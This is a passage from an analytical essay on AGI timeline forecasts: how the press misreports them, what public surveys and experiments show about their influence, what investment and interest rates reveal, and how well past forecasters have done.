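| The revision dates from January 2026 | Updates in April and August moved the dates earlier | The day of issue: the article passes over both updates |

Voss is partly right. The December post mentions energy, chip production and investment as possible limits on growth, but not as the main reason for the new dates. Voss also gives January as the month of the revision, but only below a headline in the present tense. On the day the article appeared, Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder was November 2027, just over a year away.

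The article leaves out the range. In December, Lifland's forecast for the automated coder had a 10th percentile of mid-2027, a median of mid-2032 and a 90th percentile of 2085. "Early 2030s" is a fair summary of the median, but it omits the one in ten chance of arrival within about 18 months and the one in ten chance of a wait of nearly sixty years or more. A reader who saw all three figures would be unlikely to describe the update as a new deadline.

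Voss's article may be based on another secondhand report. Capacity's *Former OpenAI researcher pushes back AGI timeline* had earlier reported the same revision, with the same two dates, "according to reporting from multiple outlets". It attributes the delay to benchmarks, "real-world integration" and complex dynamics, and Voss lists the same three things in the same order. Either Voss worked from Capacity's article or both drew on a common source. Nobody in this chain had made a new forecast, so five articles with the date 2034 are no better evidence than one. A reader who found both pieces in a search, along with those from January, could mistake their agreement for confirmation.

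News reports also often fail to distinguish an author's forecast from an institution's. The Independent called 2034 the AI Futures Project's prediction, although the group publishes separate forecasts for each named author. In January, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's AGI medians were four years apart, and the group had not agreed on a single date.

### What reviews and trackers add

Readers who distrust newspapers may turn to a review that collects many forecasts in one place. Reviews help them find forecasts and compare their dates. The better ones also assess what each forecast measures, as 80,000 Hours does when it criticises the robotics condition in the Metaculus test. But a review misses any changes made after its last edit, and the AI Futures Project alone changed its dates in April and August 2026.

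Specialists make some of the same mistakes as journalists when they summarise other people's work. The AI Futures Project briefly summarised rival forecasts in its December post. It wrote that AI researchers had "an AGI median of 2047 or 2116, depending on the definition", but neither survey question mentions AGI. The 2047 median is for high-level machine intelligence and the 2116 median is for full automation of labour. The post gave the median of Cotra's 2020 report as 2050, while Epoch AI's review gives 2052. It also said that Anthropic and OpenAI "say things like 2027 and 2028", but Anthropic's 2027 was part of an earliest possible window and OpenAI's 2028 was a target for an automated researcher. These errors matter little to the post, which is about the group's own model, but anyone who copied the dates into a table of AGI forecasts would repeat all four.

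The RAND review by Sarma and colleagues is much more thorough and explains well why definitions matter, although its text is mostly machine-drafted and it makes a minor error about full automation of labour. Its newest figure from the AI Impacts survey went out of date in September 2026, when the next round appeared. The review is still useful for its arguments, but the survey itself is a better source for the dates.

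Trackers stay current by updating automatically, but they can make it harder to tell which event is being forecast. The AI Futures Project's December post cites a tracker that combines questions from Metaculus and the prediction market site Manifold into a 50% chance of AGI by 2030. The two well-known Metaculus questions alone use very different tests for AGI, so a combined date doesn't describe a single event. When the date changes, readers have to open the underlying questions to find out which forecasts changed and why.

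The *International AI Safety Report* avoids these problems by not giving a date. It describes a range of possible futures and the evidence for each. An article that cites it for the year AGI will arrive has either misread it or taken the year from a forecast the report mentions.

### A tracing procedure

The following steps take a few minutes for most headlines. The order matters, because an early step often settles the question.

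1. Write down who expects what, by when and with what probability, according to the article. Check whether the headline and the text agree.
2. Follow the links to a page by the forecasters themselves. If the article cites only other articles, search for the forecaster's name and the milestone. If no first-hand page turns up, give the date no weight.
3. Decide whether the date is a forecast, a target, an earliest possibility, a proposal or part of a story.
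4. Copy the forecasters' definition of the event, and note whether the article has put another milestone in its place.
5. Find out whether the year is a mode, a median or the output of a model, whose it is, and how wide the range around it is.
6. Look for conditions, such as "if AGI arrives before 2100" or "if nobody slows development down".
7. Note the day of issue, then check the forecasters' website for anything newer.
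8. If the article reports a change, compare the old and new figures for the same person, the same event and the same statistic.

A reader who started with the October article could have noticed a problem at step 1, because the headline refers to AGI but the text discusses superintelligence. Step 7 would have been enough to reject the article as news, because the AI Futures Project's dated list of posts includes two timelines updates later than the one from December.

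A more recent example involving the same forecasters is Axios' *First look* (2026), published on 9 July under the headline *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence*. The article reports that the AI Futures Project, in a new essay called *AI 2040*, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040. The headline matches the text, and Axios correctly describes the essay as a proposal. But someone who remembers *AI 2027* and the coverage in January could easily conclude from the new title that the group had postponed its forecast again, from 2034 to 2040.

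The original source is *AI 2040: Plan A*, by Kokotajlo and five co-authors, subtitled "The least bad plan we currently know of". Most of the answer comes from step 3. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarizing an 80,000 Hours interview with Kokotajlo, write that Plan A "is not a prediction of what will happen". The event is superintelligence, which comes later than AGI. The year is a goal, so it has no median or range, and reaching it depends on slower research, more openness from the AI companies and a wider spread of power among companies and countries.

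A search for newer forecasts finds the ones from August, in which Lifland and colleagues assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Those forecasts cover what happens if nobody adopts a plan like *AI 2040*, so Kokotajlo can expect an automated coder in 2027 without contradicting the plan's date of 2040 for superintelligence. The comparison in step 8 also fails, because a proposed year is not a revision of a predicted one. With the missing parts added, the claim reads: "In July 2026, six authors proposed that companies and governments hold back superintelligence until 2040, because they expect it much sooner if nobody does."

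## How the public, governments and investors use the forecasts

An AGI forecast affects a decision only if a different date would have led to a different choice. There is little good evidence that published forecasts change decisions. Much of the public doesn't share the forecasters' expectations, and governments and investors usually have other reasons for choices that seem to follow from a forecast.

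### What the public expects

Most Swedes do not expect AGI at all. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) reports a survey conducted between June and October 2024. Of a random sample of 4,046 adults, 1,026 answered, online or on paper. Respondents said whether AI would lead to each of six developments and, if so, how soon, with options from less than a year to more than 20 years. The development that stood for AGI was computers or robots that can do all types of jobs as well as humans.

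| Expected | AI does all jobs as well as humans | Superintelligence beyond human control | Major rise in unemployment | Major medical breakthroughs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 5 years | 4.8% | 3.1% | 9.0% | 22.1% |
| In 6–10 years | 8.3% | 6.4% | 18.8% | 35.2% |
| In 11–20 years | 9.8% | 13.7% | 11.0% | 21.2% |
| In more than 20 years | 5.4% | 10.8% | 2.1% | 4.1% |
| Never | 71.6% | 66.1% | 59.1% | 17.4% |

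The paper's abstract says that respondents projected AGI "beyond 20 years", but only 5.4% chose that answer. About 13% expected it within ten years. Among the minority who expected AGI at all, the median answer was 11 to 15 years.

The 71.6% figure also suggests more certainty than respondents expressed. They could only say that AI will or will not lead to a development, and the researchers counted every "will not" as "never". Someone who gave AGI a 40% chance would have had to choose "will not". Fors Connolly and colleagues add that the wording may have made respondents more sceptical, because their question resembles the AI Impacts question on full automation of labour, which produces far later dates than the one on high-level machine intelligence.

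More respondents expected uncontrollable superintelligence (34%) than expected AI that can do every job (28%). These answers can be consistent, since a machine might outwit everyone but still be unable to do some physical jobs, such as cutting hair. But respondents may also have reacted quickly to six separate sentences, and the researchers say it is unclear how informed the public's guesses are.

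Fors Connolly and colleagues also conclude, on thin evidence, that people who know more about AI expect advanced AI later. Respondents rated their own knowledge on a four-point scale, and the rating was significantly correlated with only one of the six dates, the one for uncontrollable superintelligence. That correlation was 0.14, so self-rated knowledge accounts for about 2% of the variation in the answers. For AI that can do every job, the correlation was only 0.02.

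Age may explain part of the one significant correlation, because older respondents rated their knowledge lower and expected superintelligence sooner. A rough adjustment for age, using the correlations in the paper, reduces it from 0.14 to about 0.09. Only about 300 people gave a date for superintelligence, and a correlation of 0.09 in a group that size could easily be chance.

*Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports much shorter timelines from the 2023 AIMS survey, which was nationally representative of the United States. The median forecast was two years for AGI and five years for both human-level AI and superintelligence. These medians exclude everyone who answered that the event would never happen. Excluding the same group in Sweden moves the median answer from "never" to 11 to 15 years, which is still much later than the American forecast.

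Much of the remaining difference probably comes from the wording. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* explains that respondents received no definitions because the researchers wanted to record how the public already understood the terms. Someone who had used ChatGPT for recipes, homework and a cover letter could reasonably think AI was about to become "general". That would explain why Americans expected AGI three years before human-level AI, although many researchers use the two terms for much the same thing. The headlines "Americans expect AGI in two years" and "Swedes think AGI will never come" could both be accurate without showing that the two countries disagree much.

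The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is more useful for comparing the public with experts, because both groups answer the same questions. In spring 2026, they gave similar forecasts for the near future. The median forecast for the longest 80% time horizon that any AI model would reach by the end of the year was 3 hours among the public and 3.4 hours among experts. But the public expected AI to reach eight hours in 2037, seven years later than the experts did.

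Going from three hours to eight takes about one and a half doublings, so the public's two medians imply that the horizon will double only about once every seven years. Recent estimates of the doubling time are around four months. The seven-year figure is rough because it combines two medians, but the gap is too large for that to matter much. Members of the public apparently don't extend a trend to reach their long-range answers, and may just be choosing a year that feels suitably distant.

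The public's expectations have also been slow to change. The institute asked the same people in 2025 and again nine months later to rate AI's likely importance by 2040 on a ten-level scale. The average rating rose by 0.39 levels among superforecasters and 0.20 among experts, but only 0.07 among the public.

More recent national polls in the United States have reported opinions about the speed and dangers of AI rather than dates for AGI. In an Economist/YouGov poll in May 2026, 71% of respondents said that AI was progressing too quickly, and 51% said that it was developing faster than they had expected (Çelebi, 2026, *Poll shows 71% of Americans think AI is progressing too quickly*). In an AP-NORC poll in October, 64% said that it was developing too fast (Bull, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Different organisations ran the two polls, so the lower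 figure doesn't show that concern has fallen.

People can think AI is moving too fast without holding any belief about AGI. In Sweden, 41% of respondents expected AI to cause a major rise in unemployment and only 28% expected it to match people at every job, so at least 13% expected a major rise without AGI. Fears about human survival may not depend on AGI either. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73% of Americans are concerned about a potential threat to human survival. In an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll described in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 33% called the risk of extinction high. Neither figure shows when people think the danger will arrive, so they are not evidence that the public expects AGI soon.

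### Whether an earlier date changes people's minds

Campaigners often assume that people will demand action once they learn how soon AGI might arrive. The political scientists Anil Menon, of UC Merced, and Baobao Zhang, of Syracuse University, tested a version of this assumption in March 2024. They randomly divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected "transformative AI" to replace a wide range of workers, from software engineers to nurses, but each group was given a different date: 2026, 2030 or 2060. The fourth group read no forecast.

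Participants then estimated when AI would automate their own jobs and other people's. They said how confident they were in these estimates and how much they worried about losing work, and gave their views on policies such as a universal basic income, limits on automation and public funding for retraining. Because Menon and Zhang assigned the dates at random, any systematic difference between the groups must come from what participants had read.

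Forecasts with earlier dates generally did not increase concern about job loss or support for any of the policies, according to the abstract of UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). When Menon and Zhang combined the three groups that had read a forecast of AI replacing workers, those participants were more concerned about technological unemployment than the fourth group, which had not read one, but their policy preferences were the same.

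UC Merced's later news article, *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), says that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious. This conflicts with the abstract and with a later passage in the article, which says that only the 2060 date significantly raised worry about job loss. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found 2060 more credible than a claim that AI was about to take their jobs. If they are right, campaigners may persuade fewer people with the most alarming date than with a later one.

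Neither of the university's summaries gives the size of the effects, but the sample size gives a rough idea of what the experiment could detect. Each group had about 610 people, so a comparison of two groups on a yes-or-no question has a margin of error of up to about six percentage points either way. A 20-point rise in support for a basic income would have been obvious, but the experiment could easily have missed a three-point rise, which might matter in a close vote.

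A more important limitation is that, according to UC Merced's news article, the forecasts hardly changed participants' views on when job losses would happen. People may not care about timing when they choose policies, or they may care but have dismissed the date they read. Either could explain the lack of any effect on policy. A single paragraph attributed to unnamed experts is easy to dismiss. An experiment that first changed people's expectations, perhaps through a long discussion with a forecaster they trusted, could distinguish between these explanations.

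Menon and Zhang also asked about responses to unemployment, so their results don't show whether a forecast of AGI in 2027 would increase support for a pause in AI development or for stricter safety rules. People's views on those policies may depend more on timing. Still, Menon and Zhang point out that research on other risks has also found that making a danger feel closer does not necessarily increase support for measures against it.

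Few studies measure what people do as well as what they think. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) ran a survey experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, and recorded whether participants signed petitions on Change.org. Signing a petition takes little effort, but it is a public act. The experiment was about AI's effects on the economy rather than when AGI will arrive, but researchers could use the same measure to test how forecasts affect people. They could show groups different dates for AGI and count how many people in each group sign a petition to regulate it.

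### Careers, study and savings

If AGI is likely within five years, a long training course looks like a worse investment, and so perhaps does a pension. 80,000 Hours, which advises people on their careers, compares the disagreement among experts to a case in which 30% of them say your aeroplane is going to explode. It argues that ignoring the warning just because the other 70% disagree would be unreasonable. The forum post *Career decisions if you take AGI seriously* (2026) estimates that AI takes years to go from demonstration to widespread use, and describes its conclusion as more about planning than about timelines.

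Advice doesn't show how people actually behave. Fors Connolly and colleagues write that public expectations can influence investment and educational choices, but their survey didn't ask about either. In Menon and Zhang's experiment, participants who had read that AI might replace them in 2026 did not significantly change their estimates of when they would lose their jobs, so probably few of them changed their plans.

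A newspaper might interview a student who says she left university because she expected AGI by 2027. The interview would show one person's choice and the reason she gave, but not how common such choices are or whether she would have stayed if the forecast had been 2040. She might also have disliked her course, received a job offer or run out of money.

Statistics on behaviour don't show on their own whether forecasts caused a change. Suppose that applications to translation courses fall by a fifth in the year after several prominent forecasters move their AGI dates earlier. The people who decided not to apply may never have heard of the forecasts, and may instead have noticed that a free app already translates well or that translators' pay has fallen. Forecasters tend to change their dates when AI improves, so new forecasts and better products appear at about the same time. A researcher could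 separate their effects by giving a forecast to a random half of a group of prospective applicants and comparing which courses the two halves choose.

Savings would be even harder to interpret, because expecting AGI soon can raise or lower them. People who expect to lose their jobs to AI have a reason to save more, while those who expect AI to make everyone rich, or to kill everyone, have a reason to save less. A fall in household saving could therefore reflect either hope or despair about AGI, and if some people save more while others save less, total savings might not change.

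### Governments

The most detailed account of how a timeline might affect official advice comes from a simulation. RAND's *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of an exercise in which participants advised the US President on an AGI crisis, with someone playing the National Security Advisor. They first learned that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. Later, a leading American AI company announced that it had reached what it called AGI and asked the government for direct support.

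Both announcements required participants to judge a claim about a timeline. The Chinese deadline was a target and did not by itself show that China could meet it. The American company based its request for help on its own definition of AGI. Participants wanted the government to be able to assess such claims quickly, whether domestic or foreign.

The participants' recommendations depended on how much time they thought the government had, which depended on what they meant by AGI. For example, two advisers might both believe that China will build AGI within a year. If one thinks of AGI as a very useful product that American companies would match a few months later, 12 months is enough time for ordinary policymaking. The other may think that whoever builds it first will keep a permanent lead, and would therefore treat the same forecast as an emergency. The participants who believed in a first-mover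 advantage did recommend a more aggressive response, which would have required the government to bypass its normal procedures.

Participants also had to weigh the risks of such a response. Measures that helped American companies could make the relationship with China less stable during a crisis, and participants accepted more of this risk if they thought that coming second would be disastrous. Less confrontational proposals included investing capital, relaxing energy regulations and giving AI companies access to sensitive or even classified data.

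Predd and colleagues provide some evidence that beliefs about timing affect advice, but RAND did not assign those beliefs at random. A participant who was already hostile to China might have assumed that time was short because this supported her preferred response. RAND could test whether timing affects advice by running the same scenario with a 12-month deadline for some groups and a five-year deadline for others. It should have enough participants, since RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* says the centre has run hundreds of simulations for policymakers, company leaders, academics and international partners.

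These exercises do not show what a real government would do, because participants didn't have to find the money, persuade a legislature or accept the blame for a mistake. Girven writes that the purpose of the series is preparedness rather than prediction, and that even participants' moments of hesitation are useful data. An official who has taken part may recognise a similar crisis more quickly, even if AGI arrives on a different date than the exercise assumed.

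Government decisions that clearly depended on an AGI date are hard to find outside simulations. Sarma and colleagues write that decision-makers have historically underused forecasts, partly because they can rarely tell from a forecast what difference their own choices would make. A minister who learns that there is a 20% chance of AGI by 2030 still doesn't know whether a new safety institute would make AGI less dangerous, or whether subsidies for data centres would bring it closer.

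One change in official practice has a documented cause, which was progress that had already happened rather than a forecast. The *International AI Safety Report*, which governments use as a summary of the evidence, was planned as a yearly publication. According to Sarma and colleagues, it needed two additional updates in the autumn of 2025 because AI capabilities were advancing faster than a yearly report could follow. Those updates would have made sense whatever its writers believed about the date of AGI.

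The influence of forecasts on the American debate of autumn 2026 is harder to judge. The Pulse of NH reports that technology leaders had warned about AI and called for steps to slow it down before it outsmarts humans, and that lawmakers then considered whether to act. President Trump called such warnings a "hoax", but invited several of the leaders to the White House and said that they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves. The warnings may well have helped to put AI on the agenda, but since Trump publicly dismissed them, he probably didn't base his policy on a forecast of when AI will overtake people. Public pressure would explain the meeting at least as well, because 57% of Americans in a poll reported by the same outlet considered AI bad for society.

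### Campaigners and company leaders

A short timeline gives people a reason to act quickly, but what they want done depends on their other beliefs. Of two people who think AGI will probably arrive in 2028, one who mainly fears that a hostile country will develop it first will want her own country to build faster. The other will want everyone to slow down if he mainly fears that nobody will be able to control it.

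RAND's exercise produced this division among participants who were all responding to the same scenario, with the same 12-month deadline. Those who were more worried about falling behind China than about threats to humanity recommended speeding up American progress or obstructing China's. Those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage in return for an understanding with China.

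In public debate, people use early AGI forecasts to support opposing policies. The *AI 2027* forecasters expect superintelligence so soon that they wrote *AI 2040*, a plan for delaying it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic also thinks powerful AI could be close and wants a slowdown. Investors and officials can use an equally early date to argue for more data centres, cheaper energy and fewer rules. Evidence that AGI is close would give both sides more reason for urgency without settling their disagreement.

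One way to test whether a demand depends on a forecast is to ask whether the speaker would still make it if the predicted date were 20 years later. A campaigner for a temporary pause might say that the pause could then wait because safety researchers would have enough time, so her demand depends on the forecast. Another campaigner might want to ban AGI because he thinks no company should ever be allowed to build it. An early date makes the ban more urgent for him, but he would support it whatever the date, so he is using the forecast to draw attention to a position he already holds.

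The same test applies to people who want to build faster. A company leader who asks for quicker planning permission because AGI is two years away would probably want it anyway, since data centres are profitable if customers use today's AI. The forecast makes the request sound nationally important. The leader may sincerely believe the forecast even if it has no influence on the request.

Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that promises of AGI are a means of gaining money and power. He calls the process "deep hype". In ordinary technology hype, expectations rise for a few years and then collapse when the product disappoints. Promises that AGI will transform civilisation are open-ended, so nobody can currently show that they are false, and investors can stay excited for much longer. The sense that an opportunity is about to close also pushes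 people to commit money quickly.

On this account, calls for caution can serve the same purpose as calls for speed. If AGI could destroy humanity, the few companies able to build it seem like humanity's natural guardians, and democratic regulation seems too slow to help. This might explain why company leaders who warn about AGI continue to build it. However, a leader who is honestly worried, and who thinks less careful rivals will build it if he stops, would behave much the same way.

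Belsunces Gonçalves relies on statements and documents from leading figures in the industry, which show how these people talk about the future but not how much less money they would have raised by talking about it differently. His theory also fits vague promises better than dated forecasts, because a promoter who wanted to avoid being tested would do better to leave out the date. A forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, with a written definition, can fail within about a year, while "AGI will transform civilisation" may never be proved wrong.

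### What AI spending shows

Capital investment in AI is evidence that investors expect AI to be valuable, but it is much weaker evidence of when they expect AGI. Sarma and colleagues treat investment as one of the more informative signals, describing it as informed bets by people with something to lose, because investors risk their own or their clients' money.

AI can earn money without matching people at everything. A data centre that costs $10 billion and brings in $3 billion a year after running costs pays for itself in under four years. If its customers use it for programming and customer service, the investment can succeed without AGI.

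Investors can put money into a company that depends on AGI without thinking AGI is likely. Venture capital funds, which buy shares in young companies, accept that most of their investments may fail as long as a few make very large returns. Suppose a fund invests $100 million for a stake that will be worth $4 billion if the company builds AGI by 2032 and nothing if it doesn't. At a 5% chance of success, the stake's expected value is 0.05 × $4 billion, or $200 million, which is twice the investment even though the fund is 95% sure that the company will fail. A journalist who correctly reports the investment as a bet that AGI will arrive by 2032 may still badly overestimate how likely the fund thinks that is.

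Competition makes spending an even weaker signal of when companies expect AGI. A large technology company may build data centres because it fears losing customers to a rival that has more of them. Its managers could think AGI is decades away and still consider the spending necessary. If managers at all the large companies reason this way, total spending will rise every year without any of them changing their forecasts.

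An investment's terms therefore reveal more than its size. Until April 2026, Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI included terms that would change when AGI arrived, which at least shows that both companies considered the possibility worth negotiating over. The best evidence that a forecast influenced an investment would be an internal document in which, for example, managers approve a power station because they expect AGI by 2029 and say they would reject it if they expected AGI in 2040. Without such a document, outsiders usually cannot tell whether the forecast changed the decision or only appeared in the presentation to shareholders.

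### What interest rates show

Interest rates reflect the decisions of far more people than AI spending does, including many with no stake in AI companies. Economic theory links them to expected growth. If people expect to be much richer in future, they have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow, and both push up the real interest rate, which is the rate after inflation. In its simplest form, the relationship is

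real interest rate = impatience + γ × expected growth in consumption

where impatience is how much people prefer to consume now rather than later, and γ (gamma) measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. If AGI greatly accelerated growth, and investors were sure that it was coming soon, long-term real rates should be high.

Investors who are unsure whether AGI will arrive will raise real interest rates by much less than one might think. Suppose that impatience is 1% a year, γ is 1 and consumption normally grows by 2% a year. If AGI arrives, it does so in exactly ten years and permanently raises growth to 10% a year. The table shows the real interest rate on a 30-year loan at different probabilities of AGI (all figures are illustrative).

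| Chance that AGI arrives in ten years | 30-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 25% | 3.7% |
| 50% | 4.7% |
| 90% | 7.2% |
| 100% | 8.3% |

A 50% chance of AGI raises the interest rate by only 1.7 percentage points, less than a third of the increase if AGI were certain. After 30 years, consumption is about nine times its present level with AGI, but not quite double without it. Repayment would hardly matter to a lender in the first scenario, so she sets her rate mainly for the second, even if she considers the two equally likely.

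A rise of half a percentage point or a point in interest rates could have many causes other than expectations of AGI. Governments may be borrowing more, or investors may have become less willing to hold long-term debt. AI spending can also push up rates, whether or not anyone expects AGI, because companies that borrow to build data centres compete with other borrowers for loans. Workers who save more because they fear losing their jobs push rates down. People who expect a catastrophe soon have little reason to save, which raises rates just as an expected boom would.

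The theory also assumes that AGI would bring rapid growth, which many economists doubt. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 69 leading economists, along with AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, from October 2025 to February 2026. The economists expected AI to become far more capable by 2030. According to InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it*, their median forecast for American growth up to then was still only 2.5% a year, slightly above the recent rate. The economists explained that earlier technologies such as electricity and the personal computer had taken a long time to affect the whole economy.

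An investor who agreed with these economists could expect very capable AI by 2030 and still lend at an ordinary interest rate. Low long-term rates are therefore fairly good evidence that investors as a group are not close to certain that explosive growth will come soon. They are poor evidence against AGI itself, particularly if it arrives late in the loan's term or spreads slowly. High rates would be even weaker evidence, because many other things can cause them.

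## Checking a forecaster's record

Whether these decisions were wise depends partly on how good the forecasters are. Nobody can say yet how good they are at forecasting AGI itself, because a median year of 2047 is still two decades away. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of settled forecasts among the field's weaknesses. But some people gave dates that have already passed, and many have forecast smaller steps, such as a test score by the end of a given year, so anyone can compare those forecasts with what happened.

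### Sixty years of predictions

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) is the best-known study of old predictions. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, an AI safety non-profit, had searched the literature back to 1950 and found 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Stuart Armstrong then reduced each of the 95 to a single year. He used the midpoint of a range, the year by which a forecaster thought human-level AI was 50% likely, or the median answer from a group of experts. If a prediction gave a date only for a weaker or stronger kind of AI, he used that date unadjusted. He also had to decide whether a phrase like "within thirty years" meant a range or a deadline.

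The predicted dates were widely scattered, often fifty years apart. About a third fell 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Armstrong and Sotala mention a popular explanation, that such a date is close enough to make the predictor's work seem important but too distant for a mistake to embarrass them during their career. They found no support for another popular theory, that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the predictor's expected lifespan.

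Fifteen of the predictions had already failed, and they had clustered at about the same number of years ahead as the rest. Armstrong and Sotala took this as a sign that newer predictions might share the same biases. That is a reason for caution, but people who always say "20 years" will be wrong many times and then right once, and their choice of 20 years doesn't show when they will be right.

The study's most striking finding, that experts' predictions looked just like those of laypeople, was a mistake. According to AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, the spreadsheet had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had misread a column that recorded how each prediction was reached, with "expert authority" as one of the options. An expert who gave reasons could therefore count as a layperson, and five people, including the inventor Ray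 Kurzweil, appeared in both groups. Even a correct finding would not have shown that the two groups were equally accurate, since most of the predicted dates were still in the future.

Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction and pointed out that the error was found only because the data were public. He still thinks experts are poor at predicting when AI will arrive, because they disagree widely, many of their predictions have failed, and psychologists have found that people rarely develop expertise at tasks like this one. An AI researcher who predicts a date 20 years away gets no feedback to learn from.

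Armstrong also compared the predictions again, with people sorted by what they did.

| Group | Expected AI in 10–25 years | Expected AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups do differ, although Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". Using a cleaned version of the dataset, AI Impacts (2015) found that predictions made since 2000 had a median date of 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. Those two groups included only 29 people. At least four of the seven AI researchers who made predictions before 2000 were wrong, because the median date for the seven was 1988.

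A collection of published predictions probably makes the field look more rash than it was. People with a startling date have more reason to publish it, so their failures are easier to find. AI Impacts compared seven surveys with public statements by people similar to those surveyed. Three of the surveys gave median dates 7 to 23 years later than the statements, and only one gave an earlier date, by two years.

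### Forecasts of smaller steps

Forecasting tournaments avoid that problem, because the organisers choose the questions and record every answer. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament put 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics to 169 superforecasters and subject experts. Outcomes are now known for 38 of the questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports the probabilities that the superforecasters and the experts had each given to AI achievements that later happened.

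| What AI achieved | Chance given by experts | Chance given by superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Experts gave each of the four results two to four times the probability that superforecasters did. The rapid improvement of large language models lay behind all four, so the superforecasters' misses are closer to one large miss than to four separate ones. Multiplying the factors together would make the four results 65 times as likely on the experts' view as on the superforecasters', but that calculation is valid only for independent results.

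Over all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about green technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the median expert $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The superforecasters therefore weren't pessimistic about technology in general.

Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. The median of everyone's answers was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not clearly beat the trend rule.

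Newer forecasts cover shorter periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey in which the website AI Digest asked 421 people to predict AI progress by the end of 2025. The respondents were mostly early in their careers and unusually bullish, and half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel was more cautious. Several of the outcomes in the lower half of the table come from *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) by Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours and is on the LEAP panel.

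| Who | Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest survey | FrontierMath (very hard mathematics), end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| AI Digest survey | SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software), end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| AI Digest survey | Cybench (computer security), end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| AI Digest survey | Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
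| AI Digest survey | Americans who call technology the country's most important problem, end of 2025 | 2% | about 0.6% |
| LEAP experts | LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming problems), end of 2026 | 14% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| LEAP experts | Longest 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May |
| Superforecasters | Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
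| AI Impacts respondents, December 2024 | Solving a problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem | about 2054 | Claimed in September 2026, not yet validated |

AGI forecasts are dates, so it helps to measure errors in years as well as percentage points. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best LiveCodeBench Pro score to reach 33% by the end of 2030. By Todd's figures, AI passed that level five years early. In the panel's first rounds, in 2025, only 23% of the experts expected AI to solve nearly all of the FrontierMath test by the end of 2030, but the best score was 94% by September 2026.

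The time-horizon forecast is still open, but the medians that the Forecasting Research Institute reports for experts and superforecasters, 3.5 hours, will very probably be too low. In May, with more than seven months left, METR measured a horizon of 3.1 hours, twice the longest horizon of April.

The mathematics forecast looks like the worst miss, but it doesn't show how wrong the same researchers are about HLMI. They expected to wait about 30 years for the mathematics and, if the proof holds up, waited less than two. If they had overestimated the wait for HLMI by the same factor, it would have arrived around the start of 2026. Their median for HLMI was 2042, twelve years before their date for the mathematics, so part of their error was about the order in which machines would learn to do things.

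More of the survey's forecasts come due soon. In the 2023 round, run by Grace and colleagues, respondents gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI could build a payment-processing website from scratch, write a song that listeners could not tell from a popular musician's new one, and download and fine-tune a language model without help. Reaching one of these milestones early would not necessarily make the forecast wrong, since "at least 50% by 2028" allows for earlier dates. A fair test is whether, across many milestones, about half arrive by their 50% dates.

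### Grading *AI 2027*

The scenario *AI 2027* makes many predictions with specific dates, and its authors have graded the ones for 2025. In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), a score of 1 means that events moved as fast as in the scenario, and 0.5 means half as fast. They estimated that the overall pace was about 65% of the scenario's.

That figure depends on how they weighted the predictions. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, where the scenario did well. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean pace of 75% and a median of 84%. The authors first averaged within categories, so that computing power would not dominate, and this gives 58% to 66%. They had good reason to choose this less flattering method, because most of their uncertainty is about what AI can do with a given amount of computing power.

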